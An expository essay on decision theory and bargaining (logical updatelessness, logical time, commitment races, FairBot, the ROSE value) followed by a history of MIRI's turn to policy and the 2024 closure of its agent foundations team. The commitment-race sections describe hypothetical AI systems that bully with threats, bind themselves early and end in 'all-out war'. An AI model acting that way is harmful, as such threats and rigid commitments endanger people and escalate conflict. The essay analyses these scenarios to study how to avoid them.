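An agent can use logical induction to treat an uncomputed fact the way UDT treats a coin. Suppose Omega runs the counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for the $10 if the digit is even. A policy of paying is worth $45 to an agent that hasn't computed the digit, as it was with the coin, but an agent that has computed it and found it even sees only a loss of $10.

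In 2017 Demski, by then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to keep the $45. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses those early probabilities to choose a policy. The policy can take the results of a much longer run as input, so the agent can compute the digit, use it to answer a quiz question, and still pay Omega.

The difficulty is deciding when to stop the first run. If the agent stops early, it chooses its policy with probabilities that may be absurd, and what it learns later can change the policy only in ways the policy already allows. If it stops late, it has settled many facts that it would have done better to treat as uncertain. No single stopping point is right for every problem, because an inductor works out the tenth digit of pi long before the trillionth. An agent that stops between the two pays Omega when the game uses the trillionth digit and refuses when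 it uses the tenth.

Stopping late has a different drawback when the fact in question is another agent's move. In Chicken, an agent that has already worked out that its opponent will hold firm can only swerve. An agent that stops reasoning earlier can still choose to hold firm, but it has little idea whether its opponent will give way.

### Logical time

*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) provides a vocabulary for this problem. One event is later than another in logical time if it depends on the other's outcome, even when the earlier event happens only in someone's reasoning. If a chess player imagines moving a bishop, sees that this loses, and moves something else, the actual move is logically later than the imagined game. Demski offered the idea as an informal aid to intuition and did not want anyone to formalize it except as part of a theory of logical causes.

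An agent that predicts another is trying to be later than it in logical time. A predictor with more computing power can run the other agent's program, while one with less can study how similar agents behave in similar, smaller problems, including the same game played by agents that have had less time to think. Demski concluded that in logical time every game is a repeated game, even if the players meet only once. An agent can therefore play tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move, in a single prisoner's dilemma by cooperating if it finds that the other player cooperates in the smaller versions.

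In the game of Chicken from earlier, each driver gets 5 if both swerve and 0 if both hold firm. If only one holds firm, that driver gets 8 and the other gets 2. Suppose A reasons for a hundred steps and B for a million. B can work out exactly what A will do, just as if it had read A's program. A can therefore hold firm and count on B to swerve, so the agent that reasoned less gets the higher payoff.

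But B can use the repetition too. A can't run B's full program, so it has to judge B by how shorter versions of B behave. If those versions hold firm against drivers like A, A expects to crash unless it swerves, so it swerves and B gets 8. A can try to influence B in the same way, so each move in the smaller games becomes a way both to learn about the other player and to influence it. Demski pointed out that multi-agent learning researchers mostly avoid this difficulty, and that nobody knows how to define what it means to both learn and influence well.

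Each driver can be sure of averaging at least 2 by always swerving. The folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, implies that if the drivers are patient enough, almost any pair of averages above 2 that the game can produce is stable. Both could average 5, one could average 7.9 and the other 2.1, or both could average 2.1 because they crash so often. So logical time explains how two strangers could cooperate in a game they play once, but it doesn't determine which of these outcomes they reach.

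Demski also reported that agents using logical induction to predict each other come to play something close to a correlated equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone, as with drivers obeying a traffic light. He noted that these agents do worse because they ignore how their choices affect what others learn. One reader asked when two agents would have any reason to use compatible notions of logical time. This is a serious question for the theory because agents that disagree about which of them moved first can each believe that the other should give way.

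### The commitment race

If agents benefit from moving early in logical time, they will want to do it. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that this could end in disaster. Kokotajlo, a philosopher by training who was not on MIRI's staff, credited Garrabrant, Demski and Wei Dai with earlier descriptions of the problem. Dai, who was not on the staff either, had been thinking about it since 2009.

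The argument concerns agents that care only about the expected consequences of their acts, not about how a situation came about. Kokotajlo called such agents bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. Whichever agent commits first can therefore control what the other does.

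In Chicken, suppose A can either study B before choosing or commit now to holding firm. If A studies B and then makes the best reply, B can foresee this and hold firm, so A swerves and gets 2. If A commits now, there is some probability *p* that B will find out and swerve, so committing is worth 8*p*, which is better than 2 whenever *p* is above 1/4. If A thinks B is as likely to swerve as not, it values committing at 4 and commits. B can reason the same way about A, and then both hold firm and get 0. Thinking more about the other driver might have warned them, but each had a reason to avoid doing so.

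The order of moves here is the order in which agents learn about each other, which may differ from chronological order. Kokotajlo added that an agent that becomes updateless in effect makes many commitments at once, and has to decide how much to think about game theory before doing so.

Commitments against bullying can have the same result. Kokotajlo imagined two AI systems that each resolve early to punish anyone who makes unfair demands. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as unfair. The other uses a rival solution, published by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky in 1975, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have made. When the two systems meet years later, they end up in an all-out war.

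The two rules can differ even in a simple case. Two parties are dividing $10, but the first has no use for more than $6. Nash's rule gives them $5 each, because an equal split maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the money in proportion to the most each could get, which is $6 for the first and $10 for the second, so they receive $3.75 and $6.25. If each party insists on the rule that favours it, their claims add up to $11.25, and each thinks the other is bullying it.

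Kokotajlo expected readers to object that intelligent systems would foresee this. He answered that they would want to, but that the advantage of committing early would push them to act before they had thought enough. He gave three replies to the possible objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people: a program can bind itself just by changing its own code, some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against, and people do behave this way where there is no government. He was not certain that the problem was big. He had once resolved to be updateless himself, and was later glad that he had been unable to make the resolution binding.

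A reader objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it. In a game of chicken, a driver wearing a blindfold can't see the other driver throw away the steering wheel, so throwing it away gains nothing. Kokotajlo replied that the race would continue in another form, because whether a blindfold helps depends on what equipment the other driver is likely to choose. Two blindfolded drivers would also still have to decide whether to swerve.

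Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher, had described much of this in 1984. He argued that if people could not deceive each other and never knowingly acted against their own interests, each would gain by becoming someone who always carries out threats, and the defence would be to become someone who always ignores them. In his example, a man on a desert island frees himself from slavery by learning to ignore his master's threat to blow up the island. The master forgets this and makes the threat again, over a coconut. The man ignores him and both die. Parfit held that it was rational for the man to acquire the disposition to ignore threats, but irrational to ignore the final one. Schwarz and MacAskill later said something close to this about FDT.

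### Refusing with a probability

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo in the comments that commitment races happen only between agents that react foolishly to commitments. If someone demanded $6 of the $10 in an ultimatum game and he thought $5 was fair, he would agree with a probability just under 5/6. The demander would then expect slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, and so would have done better to ask for the fair share. The same sum gives a response to any demand:

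| Demand | Accept with probability just under | Demander expects just under | Responder expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83.3% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71.4% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 55.6% | $5 | $0.56 |

This is better for both sides than rejecting everything under $5. It also doesn't depend on when the demander decided, so committing first brings no advantage. In Chicken, a driver who thinks 5 is fair and meets an opponent committed to driving straight would swerve with a probability just under 5/8. The opponent then averages just under 5. The responding driver averages about 1.25, compared with 2 from always swerving, and the two crash about 37.5% of the time.

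After a MIRI workshop, Yudkowsky (2013) published an earlier form of the idea in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. He considered a prisoner's dilemma that two programs play four times. Each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. The first program might offer to cooperate in only three rounds while the second cooperates in all four, which would give the first 14 and the second 9. The second should refuse, even though 9 is more than 8, because any program that accepted would never get a better offer.

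Suppose instead that the disagreement is honest. You think 12 and 12 is fair, and the other player thinks the fair result is 11 for you and 13 for them. If you accept 11 and 13, you reward people for having ideas of fairness that favour them. Yudkowsky suggested that you could safely accept something like 10 and 11. You get less, but the other player also gets less than the 12 you were willing to give. In 2017 *Cooperative Oracles* formalised this by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes that it does not regard as exploiting it.

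Another commenter on the 2013 post, Stuart Armstrong, proposed giving each player what the *other* player considers fair for them, so you would get 11 and the other player 12. Both do better than with 10 and 11. But the other player would still get 12 if it thought you deserved less, so it has no reason to keep its claims moderate. Yudkowsky's version gives each side that reason, but leaves both with less when they honestly disagree.

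### When both sides think they are being fair

The probabilistic rule also loses money when the two players sincerely disagree about what is fair. Suppose A thinks an even split of $10 is fair, B thinks it deserves $6, and both follow the rule. If B makes the demand, it asks for $6 and A accepts about five times in six, so B averages $5 and A $3.33. If A makes the demand, it asks for $5. B thinks A deserves only $4 and accepts about four times in five, so both average $4. They lose a sixth of the money on average in the first case and a fifth in the second, although neither was trying to exploit the other. If each sincerely thinks it deserves $8, the responder accepts only one demand in four.

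Such losses are tolerable when agents split a small sum many times, but much worse when failing to agree means war. The rule protects an agent from opponents who would adjust their demands to its response, but Kokotajlo's two AI systems have already committed to their demands.

Yudkowsky's rule punishes demands above his idea of a fair share, so that others will want to adopt that idea. The mathematician Martín Soto, who was not on MIRI's staff, objected that another agent can likewise punish Yudkowsky in proportion to how far his idea of fairness is from its own. Each is then trying to shape the other's incentives, and the rule doesn't determine which should adapt. Yudkowsky answered that he did not expect intelligent agents to compete over who reasons at the higher level, and that one should refuse to give anything extra to an opponent that does. Soto replied that refusing also hurts the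 one who refuses.

Dai was less confident than Yudkowsky that a good solution existed even in theory. He did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's advice about one game into a decision theory, even an informal one. He thought agents might just try to win such races as cleverly as they could, or mix racing with trade. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he did not know how to solve, and said he had been describing properties a solution would need.

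Kokotajlo thought that any simple rule of this kind might do worse than a wise person would. He suggested giving an agent a firm constraint against letting others exploit it, or having it avoid thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it had studied bargaining in general. He was optimistic overall, because people are not very good at handling these problems and society still mostly functions. Dai replied that people often give in to empty threats, and that AI systems that learned about bargaining from people might be no better at it.

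### Cooperation by proof

One attempt to get past mutual suspicion predates logical induction. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each player can read the other's source code. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* uses the term "open-source games" for such games, in which players delegate their choices to programs that can read each other.

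An obvious program for this game cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It is safe, but it defects if even one line of the opponent's code is different. FairBot, the simplest of the new programs, instead searches for a formal proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates.

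When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, the same result that leads the program in the five-and-ten problem to take the $5:

1. Suppose there is a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. Each program's search finds that the other cooperates, so each cooperates.
3. The programs' proof system can carry out this reasoning. It can therefore prove that if "both cooperate" has a proof, then both cooperate.
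4. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove that both cooperate. Each program finds the proof and cooperates.

The argument depends on what the programs do, not how they are written, so two FairBots by different programmers also cooperate, as long as each searches far enough. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could safely defect. A second design, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

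*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) was only partly MIRI's work. The conference version lists Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky at MIRI and Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley. It lists the other three authors, Patrick LaVictoire, Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff, at technology companies.

The proof works because both programs are aiming at the same outcome. Suppose two programs are dividing $10, and each accepts a particular split if it can prove that the other will accept it. If both aim at 5 and 5, Löb's theorem implies that both will accept. If one aims at 5 and 5 and the other at 4 and 6, neither finds a proof and they get nothing. Robust cooperation removes the need for trust once the parties share a target, but it doesn't determine which target they should choose.

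### The ROSE value

In 2022 the mathematician Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, looked for a bargaining solution that would not reward threats. His sequence *Unifying Bargaining* began by connecting several existing solutions, including Nash's. One of them, the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value, applies to games in which two players can pay each other. Each player starts with half of the largest total they could earn together. The adjustment to this even split comes from a hypothetical game in which each player tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other's. The player who would come out ahead in that game receives half the difference from the other.

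The imaginary fight makes threats valuable, which is the problem Nash left out in 1950. Appel noted in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (2022) that a player who acquires a way to do $1,000 of harm, at no cost or benefit to itself, can demand $500 for not using it.

Appel's replacement was the ROSE value, which stands for random-order surplus extraction. The simplest case has one player, Bob, who can act, and another, Alice, who can only pay him. The amounts below are invented:

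| Bob's action | Alice gets | Bob gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| His favourite | $10 | $40 | $50 |
| Best for the pair | $60 | $30 | $90 |
| Harm Alice | −$90 | $40 | −$50 |

Without the third action, the CoCo value gives Bob $60 and Alice $30. With it, Bob gets $110 and Alice loses $20, because the ability to do another $100 of harm is worth $50 to him. The third action doesn't change the ROSE value, under which Alice pays Bob just enough to choose the action that is best for the pair. He could have had $40 by choosing the action that is best for himself, so she pays him $10, leaving her with $50 and him with $40.

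For this simple case, Appel proved that no other answer satisfies five conditions. Each player must get at least what it can secure alone, and the two must not waste money. Redundant options must make no difference, and neither must the power to do costless harm. Finally, Bob must never do worse for having more options. With the amounts above, the proof goes as follows:

1. Give Bob only two options, the action that is best for the pair and a button that pays Alice $50 and him $40. These are also the amounts that each can secure, and they add up to the maximum of $90, so this must be the result.
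2. Let Bob burn any amount of either player's money at no cost. By the condition on costless harm, the result stays the same.
3. Add his favourite action and the harmful one. He could already produce both by pressing the button and burning $40 or $140 of Alice's money, so they are redundant.
4. Take away the button and the burning, which leaves the original game. Losing options can't help Bob, so he gets at most $40, and his favourite action secures that much. Since they waste nothing, Alice gets $50.

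When both players can act, the ROSE value averages each player's payoffs from moving first and moving second. The first mover chooses knowing that the other will do what is best for itself, and takes all the gains that remain after paying the other the minimum needed to cooperate. If the drivers in Chicken can pay each other, the first mover gets 8 and the second gets 2. A fair coin decides who goes first, so each driver's value is 5. The ROSE value thus gives agents an equal chance at the first-mover advantage they would otherwise race for.

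Appel also found a link to Yudkowsky's rule. Suppose each driver thinks it fair to go first, so refuses to let the other have more than 2. They start from 2 each, and splitting the remaining 6 evenly gives each driver 5.

Appel's first version failed with three or more players. In his example, the residents of a house share it with a bomb, which is treated as another player and would lose $1 by not exploding. The first version gave the bomb a payoff of nearly −$1, so it would have done better to explode. Drawing a random order for all the players fixed this.

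The ROSE value does not stop every threat. If Bob gains $10 from an action that costs Alice $100, she still pays him $10 not to take it. Appel also warned that it could fail against conditional threats, where a player promises harm unless the other complies. He had no proof he was satisfied with for the general two-player case. Where players cannot pay each other, a game can also have several ROSE outcomes, and the players may disagree about which to choose.

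One reader objected that a baker who has already baked a loaf, and can only sell it to Alice or throw it away, gets one cent for it, which doesn't cover the ingredients. He has to agree on a price before he starts baking. Another reader pointed out that the ROSE value has little to do with decision theory as such. It offers a definition of fairness for agents that want one, which Yudkowsky had assumed in 2013. An agent that prefers the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has no particular reason to switch to the ROSE value.

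### Soto's case against relying on updatelessness

By early 2024, a standard reassurance among some people who worried about conflict between advanced AI systems was that superintelligences (systems far more capable than people) would be updateless and therefore cooperate. Soto argued against this in a LessWrong essay that February. He had worked on logical updatelessness with Demski during a research fellowship and discussed related ideas with staff at the Center on Long-Term Risk, another research group.

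He began with the trade-off between learning and strategy. An agent that lets its actions depend on a fact can use that fact, but it also lets other agents influence it through the fact. The agent can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, others can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent is still updateless. An agent that knew exactly where each fact would help or hurt could plan for every case in advance, but usually it doesn't know what situations it will face. The framework that Soto and Demski built with logical inductors did not remove the trade-off, and no theorem settled what the agent should update on.

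One of the two main worries Soto drew from this is that an agent may get stuck with a bad prior. If it initially thinks most others will give way, it commits to being aggressive and stops considering evidence that would have changed its mind. He compared this to a gambler who stakes everything on each favourable bet and eventually goes broke, while one who stakes only a fraction survives. He acknowledged that agents who update too readily may also lose out because others exploit them, and he did not know which effect would be stronger.

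The other worry is that updateless agents with different priors can adopt policies that conflict, even if each policy is the best one by its own agent's prior. Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily help, because more capable bargainers have better ways both to reach agreement and to gain a larger share. Similarly, a Go system that becomes more capable finds it easier to beat a person but not to beat a copy of itself. Soto thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would adopt the same high degree of updatelessness and easily avoid commitment races.

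Yudkowsky replied that Soto had misdescribed updatelessness. He said that an updateless agent still learns, but reacts to each new fact as its past self would have wanted, so information can never harm it unless someone specifically punishes it for knowing something. Soto accepted the correction and said that he had exaggerated for lay readers when he described such agents as scared of information. He argued that the agent must still decide beforehand which actions will depend on which facts, and that it may decide wrongly. Yudkowsky's point holds when one judges by the agent's own prior, but Soto's worry is about agents whose prior is bad.

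Another commenter suggested a compromise in which an agent is updateless about observations, such as coin tosses, but updates on everything it computes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, but it would refuse to pay when Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin toss, a loss the commenter was willing to accept. Soto answered that other agents might not follow the same rule, and that committing early could still be an advantage against those that did. He also doubted that there is a sharp line between computing and observing, although the commenter saw no practical difficulty in drawing one.

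Some technical ideas offered more hope. Appel had unpublished results suggesting that good updateless policies are not very hard to compute if few facts are harmful to learn. One reader proposed that programs first try to agree on a joint plan by a method like robust cooperation. If that fails, each program should cap the other's payoff slightly below what it considers fair. Soto thought that this could work between agents with suitable priors, but checking whether the other program will keep to the plan means thinking about that program, which agents in a commitment race try to avoid. He was also hopeful about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave nobody worse off. He was more doubtful about open-minded updatelessness, which lets an agent revise its prior when it thinks of new possibilities, and regarded it as a way of choosing better commitments within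 the trade-off.

One commenter thought the problem lay in game theory itself, and that nobody would ever reduce multiplayer games to single-player problems. Soto agreed that the obstacle was fundamental, but he had argued only that no rule works for every possible prior. He thought measures suited to the agents likely to exist could make the problem much smaller, perhaps negligible.

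## How the institute turned to policy and closed the team, 2017 to mid-2024

When Soto published his essay in February 2024, agent foundations had not been MIRI's main project for seven years. MIRI had replaced it with an engineering programme, was disappointed with that programme by the end of 2020, and had since lost most of its hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time.

### An engineering programme beside the theory

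MIRI called 2017 a "big transitional year" because its new projects relied much more on hands-on programming. It had the money to start them, and in late December it announced that donations had passed the last of its fundraising targets for the year (MIRI, 2017).

Soares, MIRI's executive director, described the new work only in general terms. He wrote in *2018 Update* that it grew out of ideas he, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein had developed, and that Fallenstein had begun its predecessor about three years earlier (Soares 2018). Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network in small steps that improve its performance. This can produce a capable system whose aims nobody understands. MIRI wanted a different basis for optimization that would apply as broadly but that people could inspect and direct from the start. Its researchers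 built software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians. MIRI also hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer.

Soares thought of this as the same project from a new angle. He called the common aim "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without constantly and accidentally talking nonsense. Students today understand what happens when you add eight to infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts. He valued logical induction for the same reason. Engineers had no use for it, but a few years earlier nobody could have written down any such theory. He told readers who were not excited by logical induction or FDT that they probably wouldn't like the new work either.

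Agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician, while the new projects could use good engineers from many backgrounds. The wider choice of recruits mattered to Soares because he thought there was little time, and many of his colleagues were alarmed by how fast machine learning was advancing. In 2017 MIRI had set a goal of hiring ten new research staff over the next two years, but by its fundraiser in late 2018 it had added two.

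Agent foundations work continued alongside the new projects, and Soares said it was still a major focus. While working mainly on the new projects, he had found a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, which asks when an agent that can modify itself will preserve a given feature. He said that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", and that he no longer spent much time writing papers.

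### Private by default

Soares also announced in 2018 that MIRI would keep most of its new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that MIRI had earlier tried to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, and had done something similar with timeless decision theory.

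MIRI worried that a theory which helped people build safe AI might also help them build more powerful AI. Soares thought that if a theory of alignment were like interval arithmetic, MIRI should publish it as widely as possible. Interval arithmetic computes with limits instead of single numbers, so where an ordinary program gives the square root of 2 as 1.4, it might give a range between 1.4 and 1.5. This protects against rounding errors and doesn't speed up a computer. A theory of alignment might instead resemble probability theory, which can't recognize a cat in a picture but was central to the discovery of machine-learning methods that can. Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which of the two a new insight would resemble.

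He acknowledged that the worry matters less if people are close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Nobody would then have time to turn MIRI's ideas into better AI systems. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how far away AGI was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it was close.

Another reason, Soares said, was that many of the researchers avoided whole areas of thought because an idea there might turn out to be dangerous to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. He also thought that early results were seldom worth explaining to outsiders. Michael Faraday filled notebooks with his intuitions about electromagnetism, and most scientists lost little by waiting until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced those intuitions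 to a few equations.

Soares also listed costs of the policy, which he expected to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and judge their ability, and would get fewer useful criticisms from outsiders. Researchers elsewhere would benefit less from its work. Donors would find it harder to tell whether that work deserved support, and keeping it secret would take effort. He still thought the policy would speed up research considerably. His evidence was that researchers felt freer, which is some reason to expect more ideas but doesn't show that they were producing better ones.

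According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), most of its research outside the engineering programme was also private by default, and the part it published was unrepresentative of the whole. Outsiders therefore could not judge how well the programme was going, or learn from it if it failed.

### "Largely failed"

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the non-public project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was flawed. They gave up partly because progress was slow, and they expected AGI soon enough that slow progress was not much better than none. A year earlier MIRI had described "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results.

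Lack of money was not the cause. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and had already received about $6.4 million that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. It felt secure enough to go without a formal fundraiser that winter. Some staff who had worked on the project left, some tried to rescue it, and others looked for new approaches.

Agent foundations was not part of this failure, and the public work that MIRI found most interesting in 2020 came from its theorists. Scott Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without first assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had developed infra-Bayesianism, which models how an agent can reason when every hypothesis it can consider is false. An agent smaller than its world will usually be in that position. Kosoy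 hoped the framework would help with decision theory, among other problems.

Demski named four write-ups as his highlights of the year. One was a revised argument that an agent following CDT will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, which he considered a fairly large result in decision theory. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) also announced, a year late, a paper by Andrew Critch on cooperation in open-source games. Critch extended Löb's theorem, which FairBot relies on, to reasoners with limited resources, since any real program would have such limits.

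### How active the team was before 2024

During 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for more promising plans, talked with other researchers and wrote up its views. It gave agent foundations and the 2017 programme what it later called "smaller-scale support". The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI made no effort to expand it.

In 2023 MIRI staff said that the team's research had never stopped but had "stuttered a bit" because of a shift to remote work, people leaving and joining, and other logistical problems. MIRI was still paying for Garrabrant's research and for workshops with the Topos Institute, a mathematical research group. The team's two sponsors, Soares and Yudkowsky, had each been spending hours a day on a technical research agenda in 2020. By 2023, the year before MIRI closed the team, neither was.

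The published record gives only a rough idea of how much decision theory the team produced each year. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) listed three new posts comparing CDT and EDT and linked to two more by Paul Christiano. Demski's list of four highlights for 2020 includes one decision theory result. These numbers don't show a decline, because the first comes from one month's newsletter and the second is one researcher's selection from a whole year. The newsletter stopped in July 2022 and returned in the spring of 2024, according to Harlan Stewart, who revived it.

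Even a complete count of posts would partly reflect what MIRI chose to release. In 2018, MIRI had said that its recent public results in agent foundations were "relatively small" compared with papers still to come, including Soares's work on tiling. Some work on bargaining and updatelessness continued in public, including Appel's ROSE value in 2022 and the framework that Demski built with Soto. This fits the staff's account of a small team that kept going without much support, but it doesn't show whether the team was getting closer to solving its main problems.

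### The 2024 strategy update

MIRI published its new strategy in January 2024. Malo Bourgon, previously its chief operating officer, had become chief executive, and Soares had become president. MIRI now had three objectives:

- *Policy:* make it more likely that major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it out of dangerous hands.
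- *Communications:* explain the situation openly to a broad audience, mainly in support of the policy goal.
- *Research:* keep investing in a range of projects, some on alignment and some in support of the other two objectives.

MIRI said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Bourgon attributed the change to developments in 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models behind ChatGPT, had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. These staff now thought it more plausible that developers could build a dangerous system with few or no new ideas. In a poll that autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until AGI and a mean of 14.6, with one outlier at 52. By then MIRI had worked on agent foundations for about ten years and still had no satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals or of games with several players.

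Bourgon also wrote that MIRI had less hope that anyone, at the institute or elsewhere, would find a technical solution in time. Meanwhile the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and for a week his article was the most visited page on the magazine's website. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

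MIRI considered policy "very unlikely to save us" but thought every other plan it knew of had even less chance. Its reasons for the change concerned how much time remained and where a small institute could be useful. Those reasons apply to any slow research programme, whatever its quality, so they are not evidence about whether the team's theorems were correct or its problems well chosen.

One person at MIRI disagreed with the strategy in a footnote to it, under the words "Lisa comments". The footnote gives no surname, but in another Bourgon thanks Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme. The dissenter accepted a short-term push on policy but thought that MIRI's real strength in the medium and long term was research. She wanted it to hire more empirical researchers and shift towards technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards. MIRI could also use its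 experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for this work. She thought that persuading decision makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus would achieve more in the next one to three years than hoping for substantial regulation. Under her plan, research would have stayed near the centre of MIRI, but the theorists would have worked on different problems.

A reader of the strategy defended conceptual research more directly. This reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought carried light, because nearly all of them took absolute rest for granted. Einstein dropped that idea and made rapid progress. The reader argued that a field can therefore look hopeless until someone finds the right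 concept, and that MIRI should support more people with unusual approaches instead of concluding from its own failures that the problem was out of reach. The example shows that sudden progress is possible, but it is weaker evidence that such progress is likely within a particular decade, since people forget most of the lone thinkers who got nowhere.

In an exchange that Wei Dai reposted under MIRI's strategy post, Yudkowsky wrote that he no longer believed today's civilization would achieve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He thought people would first have to increase their own intelligence, because existing institutions could not tell real alignment research from worthless research. Dai asked why, in that case, he relied so heavily on the argument that alignment is hard, since policymakers wouldn't be able to tell whether he was right about that either.

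### The closure

At first MIRI seemed likely to keep some of its technical research. In its January strategy, it said it would continue its alignment programmes and expand its research team. In the spring Stewart said that MIRI was still supporting several technical programmes, and announced a technical AI governance team to study how regulation could work in practice. The team had two members, Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and MIRI hoped to have five to eight by the end of the year.

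MIRI announced the agent foundations team's closure in the next few months, in three short paragraphs of a newsletter. It named only Garrabrant among the researchers who would leave at the end of June. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they grew more doubtful that this kind of work would produce significant results in time, and they turned to other priorities.

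Senior leaders had considered changing what the team worked on or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. Under the second option, MIRI would have provided the legal and financial home, and the group would have spent only money given for its own work. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, already had such an arrangement. MIRI wrote that parting ways "made the most sense" but did not explain why it rejected the alternatives. It praised the team's work and thanked its members for their years of service.

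The stated reason, that MIRI's leaders had lost hope in the research, explains why MIRI stopped paying for it, but explains less well why MIRI declined to host a group that other donors would have funded. Sponsorship takes up administrative time and ties a group's reputation to its host's, and either might have been reason enough to refuse.

In August, Demski wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found new funding. The closure had begun to slow the research months before the team left, because much of his research time in the first half of the year had gone into the discussions that led to the decision, and then into applying for grants and jobs. Several people, some of them at MIRI, had advised him to continue with roughly the same work, and he intended to.

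On the secrecy policy, he said that working at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out on highly secretive research, because he found it hard to see how such work could affect the future. There had always been an idea that a good enough result would lead to something, but it was never clear to him what. He still thought some research should stay secret, mainly work that could make AI dangerously capable. But private research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and his impression was that this slowed it down significantly, "contrary to some views at MIRI".

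In 2018 Soares had predicted the opposite. He saw the loss of outside feedback as a drawback but expected greater freedom of thought to outweigh it. Neither Soares nor Demski had measurements to support his view, and MIRI never ran comparable projects in public and in private. Demski had hindsight and years of experience under the policy, but he wrote soon after losing his job. Soares said that the most ambitious of the private projects had failed, but he could not say why, so secrecy may or may not have contributed.

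### Was it the right decision?

Readers of MIRI's announcement on LessWrong disagreed about the closure, and some wanted to know what MIRI had learned from a decade of this research. The sharpest criticism was that the closure conflicted with MIRI's own plan. One commenter pointed out that a pause in AI development is useful only if people do something with the extra time, and asked why MIRI, if it wanted governments to allow time for a solution, wouldn't at least sponsor research on the problems that someone would have to solve. Another said the goal should be to maximize the length of the delay multiplied by the rate at which researchers gain insights, a measure by which a ten-year pause with no useful research is worth nothing.

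According to MIRI's January strategy, Soares and Yudkowsky thought that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of ability. They wanted people to use a pause to find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to those who benefited. On that view, a pause could be very valuable even if no one worked on decision theory during it. The first commenter had anticipated this and argued that enhanced researchers would surely want as much earlier work as possible to build on.

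That reply is stronger for some results than for others. A theorem such as the one behind FairBot will still be true in fifty years and will save work for whoever needs it. Unfinished attempts at a theory of logical counterfactuals may save much less, particularly if they start from the wrong concepts. But theorists also pass on skills and half-formed ideas that they never write down, and secrecy at MIRI had made it more likely that ideas would go unwritten. If the theorists move into other work, a later generation will have to rediscover what they knew.

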